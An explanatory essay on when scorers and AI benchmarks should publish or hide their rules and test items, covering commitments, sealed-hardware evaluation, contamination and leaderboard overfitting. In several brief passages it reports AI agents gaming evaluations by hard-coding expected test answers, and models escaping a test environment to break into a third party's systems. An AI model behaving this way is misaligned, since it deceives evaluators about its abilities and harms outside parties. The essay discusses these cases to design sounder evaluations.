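People have manipulated Community Notes, but the known cases didn't require the scoring code. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to protect 84 posts by the prime minister and others in the Conservative Party. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, and an unusually high share of the notes later disappeared. Indicator believes this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel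 that asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts.

Voting notes down is easier than faking agreement, because a note needs support from both sides. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* suggest that if 5–20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress helpful notes of their choice. The attacks that have come to light would have been just as easy if X had kept its formula secret. But someone may have faked agreement without being caught, since a successful attempt would look real, so the evidence doesn't show that openness is harmless.

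### Letting an auditor inspect the rule

A scorer that won't publish its rule can show it to someone who promises not to reveal it. Citron and Pasquale proposed this compromise for credit scores. They suggested that the US Federal Trade Commission inspect most scoring systems biannually, and more often if a system had caused trouble.

An auditor who can see everything would find the marketplace's secret bonus for advertisers by picking sellers at random and recalculating their scores from the original records. If 1% of sellers have a bonus, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can also ask questions that cryptography can't answer, such as whether the marketplace should be rejecting 15% of its reliable sellers, or why it counts automatic replies.

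But everyone else has to trust the auditor, and an auditor paid by the scorer has a conflict of interest. The audit also has to cover the right things. Someone who inspected only FrontierMath's problems and scoring code would not have learned about OpenAI's access, which was set out in a contract. An auditor who inspects the formula in March also can't be sure that the marketplace still uses it in April.

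### Proving that the rule has not changed

A cryptographic commitment solves the last of these problems. It lets a scorer fix its rule in public without revealing it:

1. The scorer puts the complete rule, and any test items, into a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint.
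3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, where it can't alter it later.
4. After the scoring, it gives the file to an auditor, or publishes it once secrecy no longer matters.
5. Anyone who has the file can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

If the fingerprints match, the file is the one the scorer had at the start. Hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the marketplace's three weights are multiples of 5 that add up to 100, there are only 171 possibilities, and a seller who knew how the file was laid out could compute every fingerprint in less than a second. With a long random number in the file, she would have to guess the number as well as the weights.

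A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the scorer used the rule. To prove this, an auditor has to recalculate some scores with the file, or the scorer has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, a more complex technique that can show that a score follows from a committed rule without revealing the rule. A scorer could also publish fingerprints for 20 rules and later reveal only the one that gives the results it wants. To prevent this, it should have to announce in advance which fingerprint belongs to which round of scoring. Legitimate corrections, like Epoch's to FrontierMath, need a new fingerprint and a public explanation.

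*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for discrimination. It gives an agent the same job applicant, borrower or patient under six names that suggest different combinations of race and gender, and compares the agent's decisions. Part of the test is private, and the paper publishes a commitment meant to let a third party audit that part without seeing it. With only a fingerprint, an auditor could confirm that the private items had not changed but could not judge their quality.

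The project also had a rule that would have passed such a check and still been wrong. An early draft divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups by the gap between two repeated runs. The result was about 2.4, which Morla and colleagues took as evidence of substantial disparity. When they worked through the statistics, they realized that the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even with no discrimination. A commitment to the original formula would have proved that they had applied it faithfully, but it would not have revealed this mistake.

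### Testing inside secure hardware

When both the model and the test questions are private, either the developer gets the questions, and might use them to prepare later models, or the evaluator gets the model, which is worth a great deal of money. Developers have usually received the questions and promised not to store them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The company tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. The test ran in a sealed environment on Google's cloud, where Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

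Hardware of this kind encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also issues a signed statement with the fingerprint of the running program. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, and only then releases the key to its own data. The program puts the questions to the model, and only the agreed results leave the machine.

If everything works, the evaluators have good evidence that the agreed program produced the score and that the developer didn't see the questions during the test. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the system around the chip. In the pilot, Google made that system and was also the company being tested. An evaluator with more reason to be suspicious might prefer another company's cloud.

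The hardware can't verify that the questions are worth asking, or that the developer hadn't already obtained them some other way. It also doesn't guarantee that the public will get the model it tested. The signed statement could include the model's fingerprint, but a customer who uses the model over the internet can't check that it matches. Arena handles this by requiring developers who list a model before its release to confirm in writing that they will release the same one. If Meta's customised Llama 4 had gone through a double-blind test, its score would have been accurate, but Meta released a different model.

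## Publishing the rule and keeping the test items secret

Commitments and sealed hardware make it easier to trust a scorer that keeps secrets, but the scorer still has to decide what should be secret. Cryptographers settled a similar question about ciphers long ago. They publish the encryption method and hide only the key, a short piece of data needed to read the messages.

### A small secret that is easy to replace

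In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not need to be secret, so that it wouldn't matter if the enemy got hold of it. The modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should assume an opponent will immediately learn exactly how the system works.

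A cipher's design is hard to keep secret, because many people have to know it and an enemy can bribe one of them or take apart a captured machine. An army can replace a leaked key by issuing another, but to replace a leaked design it has to invent a new one and get it to everyone in the field. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find weaknesses that the designers missed. The principle allows extra secrecy, and governments often hide the ciphers that protect classified information, but a good cipher should be safe even if its design is public.

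In a trust benchmark, the scoring rule is like the cipher and the choice of test items is like the key. If a test leaks, the scorer writes new items and keeps the rule. A scorer that judges ordinary business has no test items, but it can inspect a sample of cases, and its choice of cases then serves as the key.

To deal with automatic replies, the invented marketplace could have its staff read 50 of each seller's conversations every month instead of timing replies. The staff would work out how often the customer got a useful answer within an hour. The marketplace would publish the guidelines its staff follow, the sample size and the weight of the result. Sellers wouldn't know which conversations the staff would read, so they could score well only by giving most customers useful answers. The marketplace could even choose the conversations after the month had ended, so that nobody could leak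 the selection during the month.

The sample makes the score less precise. If a seller gives useful answers 80% of the time, a sample of 50 could easily put her anywhere from 69% to 91%. This measure has a weight of 20 points, so her total could be off by about 2 points either way. That seems a small error to accept in order to remove a trick worth 12 points.

### Private content and public design

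Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a similar division for AI in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They want scorers to keep a benchmark's content private, including its questions and answers, but publish its design, which is the quality the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

They hide the questions because developers train models on most of the internet, including any tests posted there. They cite an informal check in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones from the same site. They then compare five tests.

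| Test | Hidden | Public |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, an American college admissions test | Questions in current use | Test specifications; studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, from the US standards agency NIST | Test data, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, error measures and detailed results |
| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Questions and thresholds | Broad task categories and general method |
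| Chatbot Arena | Prompts, until users write them | Ranking formula and part of the data |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Some medical items, to protect patients | Almost everything else, including scoring code |

Truong and colleagues consider the SAT a good model for AI benchmarks, and NIST's face recognition test is similar to it. To score better, a company's software has to recognise faces it has never seen, and knowing how NIST counts false matches doesn't make that easier. Besides the ranking, NIST's reports cover problems such as demographic bias.

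SEAL hides its questions just as carefully and excludes models that may have seen them before. But Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that the tasks in this data could resemble those in the test, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the test. HELM's questions are public, so anyone can rerun the benchmark or train a model on it.

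The proposal is unclear about whether the scoring rule should be public. Truong and colleagues want to publish a benchmark's design and hide its content. They classify the rule for marking answers and the method of combining marks into a score as content, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria and scoring methods as parts of the design. They would also hide scoring thresholds, and they conclude from Chatbot Arena that a benchmark's aggregation rules should be private. A scorer could cite the paper to support either publishing or hiding its rule.

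They argue that developers can optimise for Arena's formula because it is fixed and public. But a model rises under that formula by winning more votes, which developers would try to do even if they had never seen it. When Meta tested 27 private models, it took advantage of Arena's policy on entries. Hiding the formula would have left that policy in place and made the ranking harder for outsiders to study. Knowing the formula might help someone cast fake votes, since a win over a strong model counts for more, but they could easily guess that.

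The case for hiding thresholds is stronger, because a developer that knows how many unsafe responses would lower its grade may stop improving its model once it is comfortably below that number. However, simulations by Ghalme and colleagues suggest that hiding a threshold can lead deserving people to stop just short of it.

### What evaluators can share when the items stay private

Canada's industry department, ISED, takes a clearer position on the rule. Its post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing the equation or code behind a score. It also recommends publishing the instructions given to any human graders, and the version and prompt of any language model used to grade answers.

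ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the test items, because developers can use the released ones to generate similar training data. Instead of publishing the withheld items, evaluators can describe how they built and validated the test, and perhaps include a few made-up examples. They can also compare a model's results on the released and withheld items, since a much better result on the released ones suggests contamination.

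CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, gives advice on transcripts (the records of what a model did during a test) in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It mentions SWE-bench, a programming test whose public repository hosts logs from the models on its leaderboard. When people discovered that a project's version history could give away the solution, they were able to check the logs to see how far this had affected the rankings.

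An evaluator with a private test can publish the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. If that reveals too much, CAISI suggests publishing the test's settings and the method used to look for cheating. Settings can matter a lot. CAISI had been running one version of SWE-bench with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted.

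CAISI also wants models to be told the rules. CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit known flaws in software. CAISI's instructions used to forbid models from looking up further details about a flaw. Read literally, this could rule out downloading the program's source code, which CAISI considered acceptable, so a model that followed the instructions literally could score lower than one that ignored them. In its new instructions, CAISI allows the download and warns that a model fails if it causes the required damage without using the flaw.

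The checks that enforce a public rule can still be secret. On programming tasks, an agent can often see some of the tests its code has to pass, and it may cheat by hard-coding the expected answers. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests with different values. The rule that the code must work remains public. Working code passes with any values the evaluator picks, so hiding them doesn't put an honest agent at a disadvantage.

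NIST is now applying the same division more widely. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme, launched in July, that tests models on data their developers can't see. Each task has a written specification, and the public leaderboard will show the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and with results from one model.

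Organisations can supply both data and models for these tests. A company that did both would know its own test items, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, so NIST would need to keep those results separate. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Hidden data can prevent contamination, but three tests cover very little of what a model might do.

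### How many jobs to inspect

Inspecting cases at random works only if people expect to be caught often enough. Suppose a seller gains 20 by cheating on a job, for instance by billing for work she hasn't done, and pays a penalty of 400 if the marketplace inspects that job. If the chance of inspection is p, cheating brings her

20 − 400p

on average. This is below zero when p is above 5%.

A marketplace that can afford to inspect only 6% of jobs should keep secret which ones it will inspect. A seller who cheats then loses 24 on average and gains 20, so cheating doesn't pay on any job. If the marketplace named the jobs in advance, sellers would be honest on those and cheat on the other 94%.

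If the marketplace can inspect only 2% of jobs, hiding which types it checks deters nobody, because the average penalty is only 8. It does better to announce that it will check only certain types of job, such as plumbing and electrical work. If these make up a third of all jobs, each one's chance of inspection rises to 6% and sellers stop cheating on them. Sellers will still cheat on all other jobs, as they would have anyway. The marketplace must still keep secret which individual plumbing and electrical jobs it will inspect.

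Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) makes this kind of argument about speeding drivers and school exams. It concludes that the best exam rules depend on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Students who find learning difficult should be told exactly what the exam requires. If it could cover anything, they might decide that studying wasn't worth the effort, just as sellers ignore a 2% chance of inspection.

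The result also depends on how much the gain from cheating varies between jobs. Suppose cheating gains 20 on half of the jobs and 5 on the other half. Hidden inspections at 2% now deter cheating on the second half, because the average penalty of 8 is more than 5. That protects more jobs than concentrating inspections on a third of the jobs would. A marketplace with a small budget therefore needs some idea of what sellers gain by cheating before it decides what to announce.

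It could also raise the penalty. With a penalty above 1,000, a 2% chance would be enough to deter everyone, but an honest seller would lose the same amount if an inspector made a mistake. A higher penalty therefore makes a good appeals process more important for her.

Concentrating the checks is unfair to customers whose jobs fall outside the chosen types, and dishonest sellers may move into the unchosen types. The marketplace could pick a new third of the job types at random every month and announce it. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that intermittent periods of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

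All this assumes that getting caught carries a heavy penalty. An AI developer that trains on test items may lose only its place on a leaderboard and some goodwill. If the penalty is just twice what the developer would gain, the chance of detection has to be above 50% to deter cheating.

### How test items differ from keys

Cryptographic keys are random, so collecting a thousand old ones doesn't help anyone guess the next. A key that is almost right is also generally useless. Test items resemble one another because people write them to measure the same thing, so training on old items may help a model with new ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, may raise a model's score above what it would achieve on unseen data.

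Practising on similar items can also lead to real improvement. If a developer trains its model on a thousand requests for help with crimes, the model may learn to refuse such requests in general, which is what a safety benchmark should encourage. But the model might instead learn to refuse only requests written in the stiff style of a test. It would then do well on hidden items in that style but still help a criminal who wrote more naturally. The scorer could check for this by having several groups independently write items in different styles, then comparing the model's scores on each set.

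A test item is also harder to protect than a cryptographic key. Two people can use a key for months without showing it to an enemy, but AI developers usually receive the questions when a scorer tests their models. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than exams, since students remember only some of the questions. Hidden items therefore lose their secrecy with use, and they are harder to replace than keys. A computer can generate a new key with almost no effort, but someone has to write and check a new mathematics problem.

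The most serious problem is that people can game a bad rule without knowing the test items. Suppose the marketplace keeps its old reply indicator but calculates it from a secret sample of messages. Automatic replies will still earn full marks, because they answer every message in any sample. The marketplace can use Kerckhoffs's principle to test the rule, by asking what a seller could do if she knew everything except which messages it will sample. If she could raise her score without serving customers better, the rule needs to change.

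Some scorers have nothing to use as a key. The app in the Kenyan experiment scored people on all their recorded phone use, so it had no sample to hide. A lender in that position could create a key by verifying the incomes of a random sample of applicants. If it can't verify anything, it has to accept some gaming or hide the rule.

If a language model does the grading and the scorer follows ISED's advice to publish the grader's version and prompt, a developer can run its own answers through the same grader and train its model to write answers that score well. The developer can do this without seeing any test items. This is probably the best reason to treat the marking rule as private content, as Truong and colleagues sometimes do.

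But the scorer could also publish the grader and have people regrade a random sample of the answers. As with the marketplace's conversations, the scorer can choose the sample after the test. If one model's marks fall much more than the others' when people do the grading, its developer may have trained it to get high marks from the automated grader. ISED already asks evaluators to report how far humans have checked their automated grades.

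### Making the score partly random

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider a different kind of secret, where the scorer publishes each record's chance of passing but hides the random draw that decides who passes. People can see exactly how much a better record would help them, and the scorer can set the chances so that gaming isn't worthwhile.

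In one of their examples, half the population has a record of 1 and half has a record of 2, the highest possible. Only those who start with a 2 deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1, and turning a 1 into a 2 lowers a person's payoff by 0.5. If the scorer passes only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 raises it to a 2, so everyone passes and half the results are wrong. Passing everyone or no one also gets half the results wrong, and the scorer can't raise the threshold above 2.

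Suppose that people with a 2 always pass and people with a 1 pass half the time. Changing a 1 into a 2 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 100%, which is worth 0.5. People gain no more than they lose by making the change, so they leave their records alone. All the deserving pass, half of the undeserving fail, and 75% of the results are right.

Randomness can help even when the scorer can raise the threshold. Suppose 100 people have records from 1 to 100, those at 50 or above deserve to pass, and adding a point by gaming takes effort worth a third of a pass. A fixed threshold of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but the people at 50 and 51 have to add three points between them, which takes effort worth one full pass.

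The scorer could instead give the person at 49 a one-third chance of passing and the person at 50 a two-thirds chance, and pass everyone from 51 up. Nobody would gain by changing a record, and the expected number of wrong results would be only two-thirds. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that, when a record is a single number and costs meet fairly mild assumptions, some rule that gives nobody a reason to game does at least as well as any other. This result counts the effort of deserving people as a loss.

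They also explain why such a rule is hard to use. Two applicants with identical records can get different results, which the law may not allow and which would be hard to justify to the one who failed. And once everyone has submitted an honest record, the scorer can see who deserves to pass and has good reason to ignore the draw. If applicants expect this, they will start gaming again. The scorer could use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it followed the draw, but that wouldn't make the rule easier to defend in court.

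Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to limit what the scorer can see. In one of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate with noisy records than any fixed rule is with exact ones. Truong and colleagues use the theory of random rules to support hidden, changing tests, on which the same model can get different scores at different times. The example with noisy records seems to fit these tests better, because a sample of test items measures a model imperfectly and the scorer adds no randomness afterwards. But it shows only that noise can help, and a small sample of items could equally well make the score less accurate.

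Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, find that a scorer that picks each rule at random from a set of candidates can do better by revealing which rule it picked. Their scorer doesn't know the right rule at the start. Like the one Shao and colleagues studied, it judges people one after another and learns from its mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues compare its mistakes with those of the best single rule it could have used throughout.

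If people see only the probabilities, there are cases in which any scorer makes at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best single rule, where Δ is the largest number of other records that anyone can switch to. With 20 such records, that is five times as many. If people see the chosen rule before they respond, the number of extra mistakes is at most in proportion to

T^(2/3) × (ln N)^(1/3),

where T is the number of people and N the number of candidate rules. This holds if the order in which people arrive doesn't depend on the scorer's decisions. Leaving aside the second factor and any constants, it comes to 100 extra mistakes among the first 1,000 people and 10,000 among the first million, so the rate falls from 10% to 1%.

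The method behind this result occasionally announces that the next person will pass regardless of her record. She then has no reason to alter her record, so the scorer sees the real one and can work out how she would have fared under every candidate rule. This works only if she believes the announcement. With a hidden draw, the scorer loses this control over how people respond, but an adversary also finds it harder to send the scorer the most difficult cases.

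These results are compatible because the two scorers have different problems. Braverman and Garg's scorer already knows which records deserve to pass and wants to remove the incentive to game. Ahmadi and colleagues' scorer is still learning, so it needs records that are honest or at least altered in ways it can predict. A new marketplace that isn't sure how to weight its indicators is more like the second scorer. It could draw each month's weights from a published list and announce them before the month begins.

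Announcing the test items in advance would be a mistake, even if they too were drawn at random. A developer that knew the questions could train almost any model to answer them. Ahmadi and colleagues' guarantee would still apply, but it only means that the scorer will do nearly as well as the best single rule. If every model can get a perfect score, no rule based on that score can separate good models from bad ones.

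## Hidden tests and how often to replace them

When a scorer sends a hidden test's questions to a developer's servers, the developer can record them, and it can learn a little about the answers from every score. The scorer therefore has to replace the questions eventually, but new questions cost money, and scores on them are hard to compare with scores on the old ones.

### Five kinds of contamination

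Contamination usually means that a model's training data include test items or close copies. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited in Cruz and Aji's *LLM Olympiad* (2026), wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly and sorts it into five kinds by the precautions that fail to stop it. A private test stops only the first kind.

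| Kind | How the answer reaches the model | Does a private test stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Its training data include the item, perhaps reworded or translated | Yes, while the items stay private | Removing test items from the training data |
| Derivative | It has read the documents the item came from | No | Items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | It has read about an event that the item asks it to predict | No | Questions about events that haven't happened yet |
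| Distributional | It has practised on many similar items | No | Changing names and numbers, then comparing scores |
| Acquired | It finds the answer during the test | No | Cutting off the internet and reading transcripts |

Derivative contamination can spoil a test before anyone uses it. If researchers write a private genetics test from published case reports, a model that has read the reports can recall the answers. Acquired contamination can occur even in a sealed test environment. In July 2026, models taking a test of cyberattack skills escaped their environment and broke into a third party's systems, though accounts differ over whether they reached an answer key.

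Some of these kinds of contamination hardly affect a safety benchmark. AILuminate's prompts are harmful requests, so there is usually no fact the model could have read beforehand. Distributional contamination is a bigger problem, because a developer can write thousands of similar prompts itself.

Scorers can't count on detecting contamination afterwards. One common check compares a model's score on the original items with its score on reworded ones. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 100 questions from a multiple-choice test called ARC. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 100% on those questions and from 42% to 98% on reworded versions, so the two scores were close and the check missed the contamination. The reworded questions kept the same answer options, which was apparently enough for the model to recognise them.

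The safest course is to keep test items away from developers entirely. The second version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to trust, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers have sent one set to commercial models over the internet and accept that it may have leaked. They keep the other fully private for final scores. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers would expose this private set, unless both sides agreed to something like Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot.

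### What each score gives away

Developers can also learn about a hidden test from their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in Kaggle's machine-learning contests, where participants submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set has about 500 right answers, give or take 16. The developer keeps the sets that scored above half and reverses every answer in the rest, which turns a set with 488 right answers into one with 512. All 100 sets are now slightly better than chance on this test. The developer then submits the most common answer to each item across the 100 sets.

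This final submission should get about 60% right. The calculation, for n items and k submissions, goes as follows:

1. The score of a random set has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the reversals, the average set is 0.8 standard deviations above 50%, which is 0.4/√n, or 1.3 percentage points here.
2. On any given item, the right answer therefore gets about k × 0.4/√n votes more than half. With 100 sets, that is 1.3 votes more than 50.
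3. Luck moves the number of votes by about √k/2, or 5 votes.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives a lead of 0.8 × √(k/n) standard deviations, or 0.25 here. For small leads, each standard deviation adds about 40 percentage points to the chance that the majority is right.

The gain over guessing is therefore

0.32 × √(k/n),

which is 10 points for 100 submissions and 1,000 items. Four times as many submissions would roughly double it, and four times as many items would halve it. On new items the developer would still get 50%, because it has learned nothing except which guesses happened to match this answer key. Blum and Hardt's own version of the attack discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them, which would bring the score to about 57% here. They prove that its gain also grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

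Kaggle's participants can see the test questions but not the answers. The attack would work even if they couldn't see the questions, because a developer could write 100 programs that each turn the text of any question into an arbitrary yes or no. Rounding the scores doesn't help much either, because the attack works with any rounding finer than about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 items, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places.

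*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' own report, estimates that participants in four ARC-AGI competitions received roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The formula above doesn't apply, because each task requires an exact grid of coloured squares and random answers are almost never right. The scores were also spread over many teams. But as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) points out, a team can still gradually tune its program to those 100 tasks by checking whether each change moves its score.

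It is hard to tell how much tuning happened. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that scores fall by 10–20% between public and private tasks, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both. Some of the fall also seems to be because the private tasks in the first version were harder. The organisers now use separate hidden sets for interim and final scores, so nobody can use the scores they receive during the contest to tune to the final set.

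### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt propose a way to report interim scores that reveals less about the hidden test. Their method, the Ladder, compares each new submission's score with the best score the participant has been told so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the participant gets it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise she gets the old score again.

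If the margin is 2 points and the previous best is 60%, a participant whose submission scores 64% sees 64%. If it scores 61% or 35%, she sees 60%. She can't tell those two results apart, so she can't use them to work out the answers. Small, real improvements still show up once they add up to more than the margin.

Random answers don't set new records for long. Each record makes the next one less likely, so 100 random sets produce only a handful of new scores. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the Ladder kept the error within what the luckiest random set would produce by itself, which is about 4 points for 100 sets and 1,000 items. They prove that its error is at most in proportion to

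(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

If the number of submissions to a test of 1,000 items rises from 100 to 10,000, this bound grows by only 12%. The gain from the attack on ordinary scores is proportional to √(k/n), so it would grow tenfold, though a score can't go above 100%.

A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin hardly changed the ranking when applied to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. There had been little overfitting in that contest, presumably because most participants try to build something that works and don't submit random answers. The result is therefore better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that contests need it.

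Participants can get around the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, quote the organisers of a medical imaging contest that counted only each team's latest submission. Some group had apparently evaded this rule, as the organisers found several accounts with identical scores on many of the test cases. When nobody answered their questions, they removed the duplicates. An AI benchmark that tests a few dozen known companies can check identities more easily than a contest open to anyone.

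### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons divides them into a practice set and an official set of about 12,000 each and aims to make the two statistically equivalent. Anyone can download 1,200 of the practice prompts (10%), and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official prompts private and runs the official test itself.

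MLCommons can check for direct contamination by comparing a model's results on the practice and official prompts, as ISED recommends. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 2% of the official prompts. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance alone should separate the two results by no more than about 0.35 percentage points. An unsafe response rate of only 1% on the practice prompts would therefore be evidence that the model had been trained on them. The check would miss a developer that had trained on similar prompts of its own, since that would improve both results.

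MLCommons also has reserve prompts, and throughout 2026 it has been building a system for deciding when to use them. It plans to retire prompts based on their measured performance instead of a fixed schedule. Signs that a prompt should be retired include that it no longer separates safer models from less safe ones and that its results increasingly duplicate those of other prompts. After each change, the system will check whether any hazard category or difficulty level has too few prompts and, if so, request new ones. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt and why it was included, and to publish its methods while keeping the prompts private.

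Discriminating power is worth measuring, but it doesn't show why a prompt stopped distinguishing between models. If every model now refuses a request for help with fraud, developers may have made their models safer, or they may have trained on that prompt. MLCommons could find out by writing new prompts about the same kind of fraud. If models do just as well on those, the improvement is probably real. Even then, MLCommons might keep a few of the old prompts in case a future model gets worse.

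Noisy grading can also make a good prompt look as if it needs replacing. MLCommons cites Messing (2026), who found that disagreement between graders over particular items accounted for 44–61% of the variance in safety scores. MLCommons plans to send human reviewers the prompts that are difficult for its automated graders, which should help.

### An assessment with ties to the benchmark

MLCommons supports its case with BenchRisk, which rates benchmarks on how well they guard against known problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions, then scores 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 in five areas. One area is longevity, or how well a benchmark should keep its value over time. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, the private version of ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark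 scored above 28. MLCommons gives the median as 5, but the median of the published scores is 5.5.

BenchRisk has close ties to MLCommons, which calls it independent. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. McGregor works at AVERI, which took part in the double-blind pilot with MLCommons. For three of the 26 benchmarks, apparently including AILuminate, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores and BenchRisk's authors confirmed them.

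The ratings are also based on expert judgements of severity and likelihood, not on measurements of how long benchmarks last. For example, the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like starts with a severity of 0.8 and a likelihood of 1. AILuminate doesn't offer tests on demand, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and gives the benchmark 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models had caught up with humans, but they had only seven benchmarks and drew no conclusion.

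A benchmark that publishes its items for other researchers to use will inevitably get a low longevity score, so the low median mostly reflects academics' practice of publishing their data. It is still useful to know that AILuminate takes precautions that most benchmarks don't, which is clear even without relying on the score of 75.

One of these precautions is to keep the grading models private, against ISED's advice. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer with the same grader could get a perfect score without retraining its model, by blocking every response the grader considered unsafe.

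### Comparing scores when the items change

Retiring prompts can change a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 20 of 1,000 prompts, or 2%. If the scorer retires 500 prompts that every model handles safely, the same model now fails 20 of 500, or 4%, and may get a lower grade.

MLCommons plans to use item response theory, which test makers developed for exams such as the SAT. The theory treats the difficulty of an item and the ability of the test taker as separate quantities on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a safe response is

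P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is how safe the model is, b is how difficult the prompt is and a is the prompt's discriminating power. A higher a means that the chance of a safe response rises more steeply as models get safer.

If prompts have a = 1, a model with θ = 3 responds safely to 95% of those with a difficulty of 0, but to only 88% of those with a difficulty of 1. A scorer who knows how difficult the prompts are can calculate θ = 3 from either percentage. Someone who saw only the two percentages might think the model had become less safe.

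The scorer can find out how difficult new prompts are by including them in a test without counting them toward the score. The same models answer the old and new prompts, and the scorer uses the old ones to measure how safe each model is. If models respond less safely to a new prompt than to old prompts with a difficulty of 1, the new prompt's difficulty must be above 1.

The theory also gives a reason to retire easy prompts. A prompt provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model, so a prompt that the model handles safely 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much as one it handles safely half the time.

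All of this assumes that a prompt is equally difficult for every model with the same θ. Contamination breaks that assumption. If developers have trained on the old prompts, their models will look safer than they are, and the new prompts will look more difficult than they are. The scorer will then give the models too much credit on the new test, even after the old prompts are retired. The prompts that link one test to the next therefore need the most protection. A single safety score may also be too simple, since a model can be good at refusing to help with fraud but bad at responding to someone who is thinking about suicide.

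### How well public scores predicted hidden ones

A contest at the CODS data science conference in 2025 gives a rare comparison between scores that participants could see and scores on a later hidden test. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*. Teams built AI agents to answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. One track tested how well the agents planned their work, and the other tested how well they carried it out. During the contest, teams could see their scores on 11 scenarios. Afterwards, the organisers ran each team's best submission on 11 new ones. Teams never saw the wording of either set.

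Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between the public and hidden results for planning (p = 0.04). They also give 0.69 for 20 teams, so the 0.62 probably covers only the 11 teams in the final ranking. For execution, the correlation was −0.13, and they conclude that the public scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

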